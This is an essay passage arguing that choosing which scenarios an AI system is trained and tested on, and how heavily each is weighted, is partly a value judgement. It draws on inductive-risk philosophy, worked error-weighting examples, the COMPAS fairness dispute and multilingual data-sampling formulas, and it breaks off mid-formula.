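# Choosing the situations an AI is trained and tested on as a value judgement

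## What a scenario distribution is and where developers choose one

A scenario is one kind of situation that an AI system can face, such as a request in Swahili or a stopped school bus. A scenario distribution is the set of scenarios that developers use to train or test a system, together with how often each one occurs. Developers have to choose the scenarios and their frequencies because possible situations far outnumber those they could collect or simulate. Much of this work is technical, but it also affects for whom they reduce errors and which risks they look for. The argument that the choice is partly ethical starts from these effects. It is related to an older idea in the philosophy of science called inductive risk, which is the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

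Developers build most current AI systems by training. They run a program, the model, on a very large number of examples, score its output on each, and adjust the numbers inside it to improve the scores. (Engineers call these numbers weights, but a scenario's weight is its share of the training or testing.) Developers train general-purpose systems such as chatbots in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pre-training, in which a model picks up broad patterns from billions or trillions of examples, from later fine-tuning, which uses extra data to adapt it to a purpose. Testing means running the model on selected cases and measuring how it does. Deployment means making the system available to real users. The scenarios that then arise, at their actual frequencies, make up the deployment distribution. Nobody knows this distribution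 in advance, or can list its scenarios when people can use the system for almost anything.

### Why frequency matters

Each training example nudges the model toward a better output on that example, so a kind of case that appears a million times gives a million nudges. If a kind of case appears only twice, the model will do badly on it unless something it learned from other cases carries over.

Factual questions show the effect fairly clearly. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on such questions. Where they could trace the training text, accuracy correlated with how often a person or thing appeared in it, and with how often the particular name used in the question appeared. One of the models, Pythia-12B, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when asked about Jack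 Back, a pseudonym of Guetta's.

*LMEnt* (2025) tested a small language model every 20,000 training steps and found that it better recalled facts that appeared often in its training data, but that frequency alone did not explain what it learned and forgot. The point in training at which a fact first appeared may also matter. Bengio and colleagues report a similar broad pattern across languages, with current systems performing worse in languages that are less common in their training data.

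### Expected loss as a weighted sum

Developers like to summarise a system's performance in one number, usually an average. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, break that average up by group. In slightly simpler notation than theirs:

$$L(f) = \sum_{g=1}^{G} w_g \, L_g(f)$$

Here $f$ is the system. Every case belongs to exactly one of $G$ groups, numbered 1 to $G$, and a group can be a set of people or a kind of scenario. A loss is a number for how bad one output is, and $L_g(f)$ is the average loss on cases from group $g$. In the simplest version, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, so $L_g(f)$ is the group's error rate. The weight $w_g$ is group $g$'s share in the average, and the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The sign $\sum$ means "multiply each group's loss by its weight and add up the results", and the total, $L(f)$,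 is the expected loss.

Rolf and colleagues set $w_g$ to the group's actual share of the population, but the algebra works with any other weights. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) gives a language model's training objective in the same form, with domains of text in place of groups.

An invented example makes the role of the weights easier to see. A health service wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions. Group 1 writes in the majority language and sends 90% of the questions. Group 2 writes in a minority language and sends 10%. Two finished models are on offer. Model A gets 4% of group 1's questions wrong and 30% of group 2's. Model B gets 7% and 10% wrong. With the weights at 90% and 10%, the expected losses are:

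- Model A: 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30% = 6.6%
- Model B: 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 10% = 7.3%

So A has the better average. Let the weight on group 2 be $w$, leaving $1 - w$ for group 1. In percentage points, A's expected loss is $4 + 26w$ and B's is $7 + 3w$. These are equal at $w = 3/23$, or about 13%, and B's is lower when $w$ is larger than that.

| Weight on group 2 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6% | 7.3% |
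| 13% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 9.2% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 17.0% | 8.5% |

Both models are the same in every row. Over 1,000 questions at the actual frequencies, switching from A to B means twenty fewer errors for group 2 and twenty-seven more for group 1. A manager who counts every error equally will pick A. Another might give group 2 a weight above 13%, which favors B, because those patients have nobody else to ask and a wrong answer harms them more. Group 2's 10% share of the questions may also partly reflect how badly earlier systems served it, since people who get a wrong answer three times in ten tend to stop asking.

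In this example the weights only rank two models that already exist. In training they do more, since they help to determine what the model becomes, and here a group's weight in the average can differ from its share of the training data. Rolf and colleagues model the link between data and error like this:

$$L_g \approx \sigma_g^2 \, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2 \, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

There are $n_g$ training examples from group $g$ and $n$ in total. The positive exponents $p$ and $q$ set how fast error falls as examples are added. The constants $\sigma_g$ and $\tau_g$ set how much of the error depends on the group's own data and how much on the whole dataset, and $\delta_g$ is the error that remains however much data there is. Because $n_g$ has a negative exponent, each additional example from a group reduces that group's error by less than the one before.

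Suppose the developer cares only about average error across the true population, and the groups differ only in size. The best training set still over-represents the small group. With $p = 1$, each group's best share of the training data is proportional to the square root of its share of the population, so if the population is split 90 to 10, the best training split is 75 to 25. These exact figures are not very reliable, because the derivation assumes the same exponents for every group, and the exponents differed between groups when Rolf and colleagues fitted their model to five real datasets. A more reliable finding from the same datasets is that the average error barely changed over a wide middle range of training mixes, while the errors of individual groups sometimes changed a lot. In that range, a developer who looks only at the average has little reason to prefer one mix to another, even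 though the choice might matter a lot to the groups.

### Inclusion, weight and the standard of a good response

It is easy to run together three decisions that developers make separately.

One choice is inclusion, meaning which scenarios appear at all. A scenario with no examples has a weight of zero, whether somebody ruled it out or nobody thought of it. Coverage is how far the scenarios in use include those that matter for a stated purpose. Inclusion also depends on how developers divide scenarios into groups. Arabic, for example, can be one group or many. *Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, observes that earlier general-purpose Arabic models did well in the standard written language but largely left out the dialects. A test that counts Arabic as a single group could miss this gap.

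Another is weight, the share that each included scenario gets. The health service included both languages from the start, but the choice between A and B still depended on the weights.

The remaining decision is what counts as a good response, such as whether the chatbot should answer a question about chest pain directly or send the patient to a doctor. In the formula, this decision is part of the loss. It is independent of the other two decisions, inclusion and weight, which alone make up the scenario distribution. Two developers can agree on the right answer to every medical question and still disagree about how many of the training questions should be in the minority language. What counts as a good response is part of a separate, large debate about which values an AI system should follow.

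### Where developers make these choices

For a language model, the biggest choice by volume is the data mixture, the proportions of pre-training text from different domains such as web pages, code or particular languages. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) improved results on later tasks by 11.6% over training without a deliberate mixture. It also found that the design choices in existing mixing methods lack justification or consensus.

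*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) surveys those methods. Two simple rules remain strong baselines. Proportional sampling weights each domain by the amount of data available, and uniform sampling weights all domains equally. If the health service used these rules to weight the two languages in its tests, proportional sampling would select model A and uniform sampling would select model B. More elaborate methods search for the training mixture that produces the lowest loss on a separate evaluation set. Somebody still has to decide what goes into that set and in what proportions, and that decision shapes the training weights the search produces.

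Outsiders can seldom check the result. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 releases of open models, which anyone can download. Two releases met the criterion for disclosing the mix of languages in the pre-training data, and three met the one for the mix of domains. The criteria are strict, and some of the other developers published partial figures. The audit left out closed models, whose developers are under no obvious pressure to publish more.

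Developers can also change the scenario distribution while a system learns, using a rule called a curriculum. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Chen and Zhu, 2020) describes the original idea as starting with easy examples and adding harder ones until the model is training on the full target distribution. It also gives a looser definition that counts any sequence of reweightings as a curriculum, regardless of difficulty. By that definition, the language model A.X K2 had a curriculum. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), its developers planned a first stage with 73% English and 15% Korean, and a last stage with 90% English and 6% Korean. The last stage made up less than 2% of all the training text, so Korean's share of the total stayed close to where it began.

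When a system learns by acting, developers often train it in simulation and have to invent the distribution of situations it meets. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a robot that must pick objects out of a warehouse bin. Objects can lie in countless arrangements, the developer may not know which are typical, and listing every awkward case "could be impractical or impossible". They propose that the developer supply an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of obstacles in a maze, and let an algorithm choose the settings. The algorithm's rule for choosing can be based on average performance, the worst outcome (maximin) or the largest gap between what the system achieves and what it could have achieved (minimax regret). The developer still decides which features can be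 included, so if the simulated warehouse has no parameter for a wet floor, the algorithm cannot produce one under any of these rules.

Developers select situations more deliberately for fine-tuning, because they write or gather a smaller set of prompts for a purpose. The Jais Team drew on material in 17 Arabic dialects and in Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters), and built special sets for poetry, cuisine, Islamic question-answering and dream interpretation. A team elsewhere would be unlikely to think of dream interpretation as a task for a language model, but people in the Arab world do ask about their dreams, and a model trained without such examples would probably answer them worse.

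Developers usually test AI systems with benchmarks, which are standardised tests that compare systems on a fixed set of tasks. The makers of a benchmark often don't state how much weight each kind of question gets. If a benchmark contains 900 questions in English and 100 in Swahili, and its makers report the plain percentage of right answers, they have given Swahili a weight of 10%, perhaps without ever discussing it. It is just as easy to overlook what a benchmark leaves out. The Jais Team judged that existing Arabic benchmarks had limited coverage of dialects, scripts and culturally specific subjects, and added its own tests.

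The last place is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer typically writes it, and a company or regulator can then rely on it when deciding whether to deploy the system. Its scope is the set of systems, uses, harms and people it covers. *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes a framework for advanced AI in which the developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a threshold, such as 0.1%, in one deployment setting over one period of time. The framework leaves harmful bias to other kinds of safety case, so a chatbot could satisfy it while giving one group of patients wrong answers 30% of the time.

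## The argument that choosing scenarios requires value judgements

The claim that these choices are partly ethical rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Evidence and engineering aims leave several reasonable scenario distributions open.
2. These distributions differ in who bears the system's errors and in which dangers go unnoticed.
3. Choosing between them therefore requires a judgement about how those burdens compare.
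4. Keeping a default distribution is also a choice.

If all four hold, anyone who settles a scenario distribution makes a value judgement, whether or not they think of it in those terms.

A choice is value-laden if the evidence leaves it open and its options differ in their effects on things people care about, so the first two premises are enough to make the choice of scenarios value-laden. This result is fairly weak by itself. *Values in Machine Learning* (Sterkenburg, December 2025) borrows the philosopher Z. B. Ward's distinction between values as causes or effects of a choice and values as reasons for it. Nearly every choice in research is partly caused by values and affects something people value, so Ward regards claims of that kind as trivial. Reasons are more interesting, and they can motivate a choice or justify it. In Ward's example, a politician who owns a nursing home company votes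 to expand healthcare benefits for elderly people. Money motivates the vote, but the politician can still justify it by pointing to gaps in old people's care.

Premise 3 is about justification. The engineer who set the health service's weights may have left a setting unchanged without thinking about minority-language patients. But if one of those patients asks why the service picked a model that gets 30% of their questions wrong, a full answer has to compare how the errors affect one group with how they affect the other.

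### Belt buckles and risk scores

The argument comes from a dispute about science. As Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, philosophers once tried to protect science from cultural differences by separating the context of discovery from the context of justification. A scientist's culture might influence which ideas came up, but those ideas had to be judged only by reason and evidence.

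Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued against this position. Earlier critics had pointed out that scientists need values to decide which problems to study. Defenders could reply that such decisions come before the science starts, and Rudner thought the reply had some force. He argued instead that scientists make value judgements when they accept or reject hypotheses, which is part of doing science. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we can accept on much less evidence that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. Like premise 3, Rudner's claim was about what an adequate account of scientists' decisions has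 to include. He left the study of what scientists actually think when they make them to sociology and psychology.

Rudner's argument is about how much evidence is enough, whereas a scenario distribution determines which evidence developers collect. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extends the argument to earlier decisions, such as the choice of a method, wherever these shift the balance between false alarms and missed dangers. A test with very few Swahili questions shifts that balance by making the developer more likely to pass a system that fails Swahili speakers, even if the developer demands strong evidence on everything the test does contain.

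Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applied the argument to machine learning, using the example of programs that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. He argues that designing such a program involves trade-offs that reflect values, much as human decision making does. In Sterkenburg's summary, Biddle finds these trade-offs in at least six stages of decisions, the first about how to frame the problem, the second about data, and the last about what to disclose at deployment.

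In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson argues that even a superhuman engineer, immune to self-interest and commercial pressure, could not build a value-free algorithm. One of her examples is a program that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes. An accuracy of 75% would be tolerable if the program switched on office lights, but a self-driving car would need near-perfect accuracy. Johnson sets the data aside because she thinks they obviously carry social patterns. Sterkenburg also sets them aside, as a familiar place for values to enter. Although the two philosophers disagree about learning algorithms, both treat the selection of data as the easier case.

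An opponent could revive the reply that Rudner's predecessors faced and say that choosing scenarios is part of setting the problem, which is the job of whoever commissions the system and comes before the engineering. The opponent would then be conceding that somebody makes a value judgement and disputing only whose job it is. The reply also depends on the client choosing the scenarios before the engineers start, which may never happen. A client who orders "a chatbot for patients" has not specified which scenarios to use or how often each should appear.

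### Matching the deployment distribution

Premise 1 would fail if there were a special reason to treat one distribution as the right one. The obvious candidate is the deployment distribution, which consists of the situations a system will meet in use, in their actual proportions. On this view, developers should train and test the system on that distribution, and then they don't have to prioritize anybody.

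There is some mathematics behind this. Statistical learning theory, as Sterkenburg explains it, assumes that cases come independently from one unknown distribution $D$. The aim is to minimise the true risk, which is the probability that the system $f$ gives a wrong answer on a fresh case:

$$R_D(f) = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[f(x) \neq y\right]$$

Here $x$ is a case and $y$ is the right answer to it. If a learning program picks, from a limited range of models, the one with the fewest errors on a large enough sample from $D$, that model will very probably be nearly as good as the best in the range. The theorem is powerful because it holds for any $D$, but for the same reason it doesn't help in choosing $D$.

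A developer who takes $D$ to be "actual use" still has to decide whose use, where and when. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained an early neural network to read digits from zip codes on real mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Sterkenburg notes that somebody still had to judge that Buffalo's mail was representative enough, and the developers themselves reported failures on writing styles that the training set lacked. A developer also has to choose whether to count questions or people, because the same records of actual use give a different distribution for each. Counting questions gives a clerk who sends a chatbot forty a day 1,200 times the weight of a patient who sends one a month, while counting people gives them equal weight.

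The deployment distribution also depends on whom the system already serves well. In the health-service example, model A had the lower expected loss when minority-language patients sent 10% of the questions, and model B did when they sent 20%. Suppose these patients mostly avoid A, so that their share stays at 10%, but would send 20% if the service adopted B. Each model is then better on the distribution that its own use produces, so matching deployment doesn't determine which to choose. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, describe a similar loop in human intelligence testing. If schools use test scores to decide which pupils get more resources, those resources affect later scores, making the test look like a better predictor than it was.

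The frequency of a situation also doesn't measure how serious errors in it are. Suppose a health chatbot receives 10,000 questions, of which 9,900 are about appointments and 100 are about chest pain. Cutting the error rate on appointments from 3% to 2% prevents 99 errors, while cutting the error rate on chest pain from 60% to zero prevents 60. A developer who weights by frequency and counts errors will prefer the first improvement, but almost everyone else would prefer the second because errors about chest pain are more serious.

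The usual repair is to attach a cost $c_g$ to errors in each group of scenarios:

$$L(f) = \sum_{g=1}^{G} w_g \, c_g \, L_g(f)$$

With this repair, the weights $w_g$ can stay at their actual frequencies. But the weight and the cost multiply each other, so giving chest-pain errors a cost of 50 has the same effect on the ranking of models as making chest-pain questions 50 times as common relative to the rest. The records of past questions can't determine that number. Leaving every cost at 1 is also a value judgement, because it treats a wrong opening time and a missed heart attack as equally bad.

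A new product has no usage records. Its developers can borrow the distribution of an older product, run a pilot with whoever volunteers, or guess, and these methods will give different distributions. Even a long record contains few unusual situations. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, point out that the rarity of such situations makes them hard to collect data on, although some will occur over enough uses.

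Matching scenarios to deployment can still be a good policy. For a machine that sorts letters, it is hard to think of a better one. Each misread digit sends one letter astray, so the errors are about equally serious, and nearly everybody's mail goes through the post office, so few people are missing from the records. But somebody has to judge that these conditions hold, and that judgement is partly about how much the errors matter to people.

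The evidence rules out many distributions. A developer who sells a chatbot in Kenya but trains it on no Swahili has made a mistake by any standard. Premise 1 only requires that the evidence leave several distributions open, which seems to be common. For instance, Rolf and colleagues found that the average error barely changed over a wide range of training mixes.

### More data and larger models

A possible objection to premise 2 is that scale may make the issue moot. Larger models trained on more data tend to improve at many things together, and if all errors approach zero, there are few left to distribute.

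The premise depends on systems making errors. If a system made no significant mistakes in any scenario, the choice of distribution would no longer be value-laden. We may be close to that point for reading neatly printed digits, but not for general-purpose systems, which still do worse in languages that are less common in their training data. The premise doesn't require one group to lose when another gains. Suppose a larger model brings the two patient groups' error rates down to 1% and 6% with one training mix, and 1.5% and 2% with another. Both groups are better off with either mix than they were with model A or model B, but the choice of mix still determines how the remaining errors are divided between them.

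Some trade-offs don't come from a shortage of data. COMPAS is a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American judges. As Johnson recounts, in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined more than seven thousand of its uses. Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled high-risk, while white defendants were more often wrongly labelled low-risk. Computer scientists then proved that several attractive definitions of fairness generally can't all hold at once.

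Suppose a program assesses two groups of 100 defendants that differ only in how many people reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags as high risk later reoffend, and it flags 60% of those who will reoffend.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Correctly flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

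An innocent future is four times as likely to earn a high-risk label in group X as in group Y. In general, let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, $v$ the share of flags that are right, and $t$ the share of reoffenders whom the program flags. The share of non-reoffenders with a wrong flag is then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot t$$

If $v$ and $t$ are the same in both groups but $p$ is not, the result has to differ, unless the flags are never wrong or the program flags no reoffenders at all. With more records, designers could only measure the gap more precisely. A more accurate program would narrow it, but until the program is perfect, they have to choose which kind of equality to give up. Johnson reads the public dispute over COMPAS as Rudner's argument in a new setting, because critics of the program in effect claim that false flags harm black defendants so much that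 a flag should require more certainty. Defenders also appeal to risk, answering that judges without such a tool would probably make more biased decisions.

Premise 2 also covers dangers that go unnoticed. Scale helps even less with these, because a larger model doesn't add a scenario to the test. In Johnson's example, American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, after trials that did not account for average differences in metabolism between them. About twenty years later, research on driving found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should, and that many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson uses the case to argue that a preference for simple explanations can carry social assumptions, but it illustrates the choice of scenarios at least as well. If the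 researchers had recruited ten times as many volunteers but still pooled men and women, they would have had a more precise average and missed the same danger.

### Reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others

The classic objection to premise 3 is that scientists may not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let the politicians, doctors or judges who have to act decide how much risk to take. Philosophers usually credit this objection to Richard Jeffrey, who published it in 1956. Sterkenburg notes that Jeffrey was less confident than the usual account suggests. Jeffrey presented it as the view we seem driven to if accepting hypotheses is not a scientist's business, and he thought it faced great difficulties.

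Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that reporting a probability of $p$ means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is $p$, which can also be a mistake. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not an act, so it involves no decision that could be too risky. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. This limited defence seems right, because a scientist can be 70% confident of something without deciding anything, but still has to decide what to write in a report to a minister.

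Johnson allows that a program might come closer than a person to filling Jeffrey's role, that of an ideal reasoner who only updates probabilities. COMPAS, for example, outputs a risk score. Its developer describes case management in five steps, with the program used in the first, assessment, and practitioners responsible for the rest. Johnson replies that the scores do sway judges, and that most machine-learning programs go on to classify or decide. For example, a chatbot asked about chest pain gives the patient advice, usually without a probability.

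The probabilities themselves also depend on the distribution of scenarios a model is trained on. Suppose a symptom is nine times as common in people who have a disease as in people who don't. A model trained on records in which half the patients have the disease should give a patient with the symptom a 90% probability of having it. A model trained on records in which 5% have the disease should give the same patient a probability of about 32%. A hospital that knows how common the disease was in the training records, and how common it is among its own patients, can correct the figure using Bayes's theorem. It can't so easily correct for a model having learned from thousands of men and a few dozen women, which makes its probabilities for women less reliable.

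Jeffrey's advice works better in testing. A tester can publish the error rate for each group instead of averaging them, and a health service can then apply its own weights. This removes one value judgement from the tester's job, which is a good reason to publish separate results. But the tester still has to decide which groups to distinguish and which scenarios to include, and a health service can't reweight the results for dialect speakers if the test didn't include any.

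The advice mostly fails for training, because developers have to fix a data mixture before they can train a model. A user who would have weighted the data differently can't recover the model that a different mixture would have produced. A developer could train several models with different mixtures and let each customer choose, which may be practical for small models. The cost of training large models limits the number of versions, so somebody has to decide which to build.

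The objection is right only that someone other than the developer could make the judgement, and premise 3 allows for that. If a law fixed the weights, the developer could just follow the law, but the legislators would have had to compare the burdens.

### Defaults

Developers often inherit a distribution by reusing last year's test set, taking whatever text is easy to download, or weighting all tasks equally because that is the software's default. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li discuss SuperGLUE, a benchmark of English-language understanding that gives eight tasks equal weight in its average score. They cite critics who found the selection of tasks in such benchmarks unsystematic and apparently guided by convenience. They contrast SuperGLUE with HELM, whose makers chose tasks for their social importance, included the detection of toxic language, and said that the selection was contestable and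 incomplete. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think that both teams made the same kind of choice and that the HELM team was more open about it.

Premise 4 can count a default as a choice even if nobody weighed any options, because it requires only that the developers could have done otherwise and could reasonably have known it. Johnson reports Douglas's view that scientists have a duty to be neither reckless nor negligent, given how much others rely on what they tell them. Negligence is a useful standard here. A team that leaves out Swahili for a product it will sell in Kenya has made a choice in the relevant sense, even if the subject never came up at a meeting. But a team hasn't made such a choice if its system fails in a situation that no reasonable person would have foreseen. Premise 4 therefore holds for foreseeable scenarios and gets weaker the harder they are to foresee.

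A developer who tosses a coin or copies a competitor's mixture of scenarios is still making a value judgement. Either method might be reasonable when the differences are small or too expensive to study, but choosing it on those grounds already assumes a view about how much the burdens matter.

### How far the argument about algorithms reaches

Johnson's second argument, besides inductive risk, is the one Sterkenburg examines most closely. Any finite body of data is consistent with many conclusions, so anyone who generalises from it needs assumptions or preferences that the data don't supply, such as a preference for simple theories. Following the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson argues that these preferences, though they look purely epistemic, concern more than the search for truth. For example, requiring new theories to fit the accepted ones suits people who are content with the accepted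 ones. If the choice between epistemic standards has a social or political basis, those standards can't be cleanly separated from other values.

Sterkenburg thinks some of these steps are too quick. Beliefs about the subject, rather than politics, can fill a gap in the data. LeCun's team built into its network the knowledge that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting in other parts. That is a reason to expect more accurate results, and calling it political adds nothing. But the team also had to choose how to measure error and how to set the network's starting values. The evidence didn't single out one option, so the team chose partly for mathematical convenience. Sterkenburg therefore accepts that designing learning algorithms inevitably involves judgements that are not purely epistemic, but denies that everything in machine learning reduces to them.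 He leaves open whether convenience belongs in the same category as ethical and social values. He doesn't assess the argument from inductive risk, though he notes that philosophers generally consider it the strongest.

The argument about scenarios relies on inductive risk, so it doesn't need Longino's step, but it should adopt Sterkenburg's caution. If two developers both want the lowest average error across the population, how much to over-represent a small group is a technical question, and their politics shouldn't affect the answer. They need a value judgement to decide whether the lowest average error is the right aim.

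### Biased, arbitrary and subjective choices

The term "value-laden" applies equally to good and bad choices, so it is not an accusation, though it can easily sound like one. It also differs from three other terms that people often use in its place.

A biased choice, in the everyday sense, unfairly favours or disadvantages somebody. (Computer scientists also use "inductive bias" neutrally, for any assumption that helps a program generalise.) Giving a minority language 20% of a test when its speakers send 10% of the questions is a value-laden choice. Whether it is also biased depends on what fairness requires, so calling it biased is a value judgement too.

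An arbitrary choice is one made without a good reason. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting a hypothesis, and Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about this figure. A manager who gives chest-pain errors a weight of 50 after talking to cardiologists and patients has made a less arbitrary choice than one who leaves every weight at 1 out of habit, though both choices are value-laden.

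"Subjective" is the hardest to separate, because people use it in two senses. It can mean that a person has to exercise judgement, which is true here. It can also mean that no answer is better than any other, but the four premises don't support this much stronger claim. Rudner drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought scientists should become precise about the value judgements they make, and called for a science of ethics to study which ones they ought to make, though he expected this to take many generations.

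### Whether moral questions have correct answers

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true. Moral realists believe there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If they are right, there may well be a correct weight to give minority-language patients, or at least a range of acceptable weights, and a developer can get it wrong much as a doctor can get a diagnosis wrong.

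Premise 1 is compatible with moral realism. The evidence it refers to, such as error rates and records of use, would not settle the question even if moral facts did. The developer would still have to work out what the moral facts are, which means making a value judgement, though one that can be true or false.

Other philosophers reject moral facts. Non-cognitivists think that moral claims are more like exclamations, neither true nor false. Error theorists think that moral claims are attempts to state facts, and that they all fail because there are no objective values. On either view, there is no correct weight for group 2 to discover. The health service still has to pick a model. Its minority-language patients will get wrong answers 30% of the time with one model and 10% with the other, and anyone who cares about the difference has to decide how much it matters compared with the majority's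 extra errors. An error theorist would describe this as setting priorities, not finding a moral truth, and premise 3 is compatible with that description.

Realists and anti-realists have reason to respond differently when two developers disagree about the weights. A realist can suppose that at least one developer is mistaken, and look for better arguments or for people with better moral judgement. An anti-realist has less reason to expect arguments to end the disagreement, and more reason to care about whose priorities are adopted and by what procedure. The contrast is not sharp, because a realist who is unsure what the moral facts are may also want a fair procedure.

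LaCroix and Luccioni use metaethics to reach a stronger conclusion, that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark compares a system's outputs with right answers, so the makers of an ethics benchmark assume that there are moral facts and that we can know them, which philosophers dispute. Researchers have sometimes tried to avoid this problem by asking the public. In the Moral Machine experiment, visitors to a website chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable car accident, such as saving the young or the old. LaCroix and Luccioni object that what people say they would choose doesn't establish what a car ought to choose. They also argue that moral dilemmas make poor test questions because philosophers designed them to have no right answer.

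The argument is persuasive about the Moral Machine, but its general claim of impossibility seems too strong. A spelling test has an answer key even though correct spelling depends on human conventions. Similarly, a hospital could test how well a chatbot follows the hospital's code of conduct without taking a position on moral realism. The result would be misleading only if the hospital presented it as a measure of how ethical the chatbot is.

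LaCroix and Luccioni recommend that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, because values are clearly relative to whoever holds them, and the word prompts people to ask whose values a system reflects. It is also useful to ask whose values a scenario distribution reflects. A moral realist can ask this too, since people hold different values even if some of them are mistaken.

They add that a benchmark for ethics would be impossible even if realism were true, because no finite set of examples can include every situation a system might meet. Failing in an unfamiliar situation can be more serious for a system that acts among people than for a chess program, because it may hurt somebody rather than lose a game. An incomplete set of tests can still be informative, but every tester has to judge which omissions are tolerable, partly by how much harm an untested failure could do.

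## Weighting languages and groups in training data

A developer who accepts that a weight is partly a value judgement still has to pick a number. Multilingual models are a good example of how developers decide, because each model needs a rule for dividing its training text among languages, and a few teams have published both their rule and the results of the alternatives. Weighting groups of people raises the same question, but people also disagree about what the groups are.

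### Four aims

A developer who sets weights may be trying to do any of four things:

- match real frequencies, so that each group's share equals its share of something outside the dataset, such as users or available text
- give every group an equal share
- make the system equally accurate for every group
- give priority to the group that the system serves worst

Matching frequencies and equal shares concern what goes into training or testing, while equal accuracy and priority concern how well the system then works for people. People often expect a "balanced" dataset, which usually means one with equal shares, to produce equal accuracy, but it won't if one group's cases are harder.

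The four aims can lead to four different choices of system. Suppose the health service from the earlier example can now choose from four models, including A and B.

| Model | Errors, majority language | Errors, minority language | Aim that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 30% | Matching real frequencies (90% and 10%) |
| B | 7% | 10% | Equal shares (50% and 50%) |
| C | 12% | 12% | Equal accuracy |
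| D | 8.5% | 9% | Priority for the worst served |

Both groups of patients would be better off with model B or D than with model C. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, and it is a good reason to look at the errors themselves as well when pursuing equal accuracy.

Researchers don't always distinguish equality from priority. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) surveys definitions of fairness, including one based on the philosopher John Rawls's principle of improving the position of the least advantaged. That principle gives priority to the worst-off group, but the paper's formula for it measures equality, because it minimises the variance in average benefit between groups. If benefit means accuracy, the variance is zero for model C, so the formula selects C even though the least advantaged patients do better with D.

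Matching real frequencies may not be neutral, as the previous section explained, and the goal is also somewhat ambiguous. Developers of language models usually use "natural" distribution to mean the amount of text they could collect in each language. By that measure, a language with many speakers has a small share if they seldom write online.

### The sampling exponent

Most multilingual developers use some version of one formula. Let $n_l$ be the amount of text available in language $l$. The language's share of training is

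$$q_l = \frac{n_l^{\alpha}}{\sum_k n_k^{\alpha}}$$

where the sum runs over all the languages and the exponent $\alpha$ is usually between 0 and 1. (Some papers use a "temperature" instead, which is 1 divided by the exponent, so a temperature of 3.33 is an exponent of 0.3.)

Suppose three languages have 900, 90 and 10 units of text, and a developer can train on 1,000 units in total.

| Exponent | Large language | Medium language | Small language | Passes through the small language's text |
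|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 16% | 3% | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 28% | 15% | 15 |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33 |

When a developer sets each language's share of the training data in proportion to its amount of available text raised to an exponent, an exponent of 1 keeps the original proportions and an exponent of 0 gives every language an equal share. No exponent directly targets equal accuracy or prioritizes the worst-served languages, because the formula uses only amounts of text, not error rates. A developer who cares about errors has to train models with several exponents and compare their error rates.

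The last column of the table shows what limits this method. With an exponent of 0.3, the small language fills 147 units of training from a stock of 10, so the model goes through the same text about fifteen times, while more than a third of the large language's text goes unused. Repeated text teaches a model less each time. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, adapt a formula from earlier work to describe this. If a language has $U$ units of unique text and the model goes through them $R$ more times after the first pass, the text is worth

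$$U + \frac{U}{r}\left(1 - e^{-rR}\right)$$

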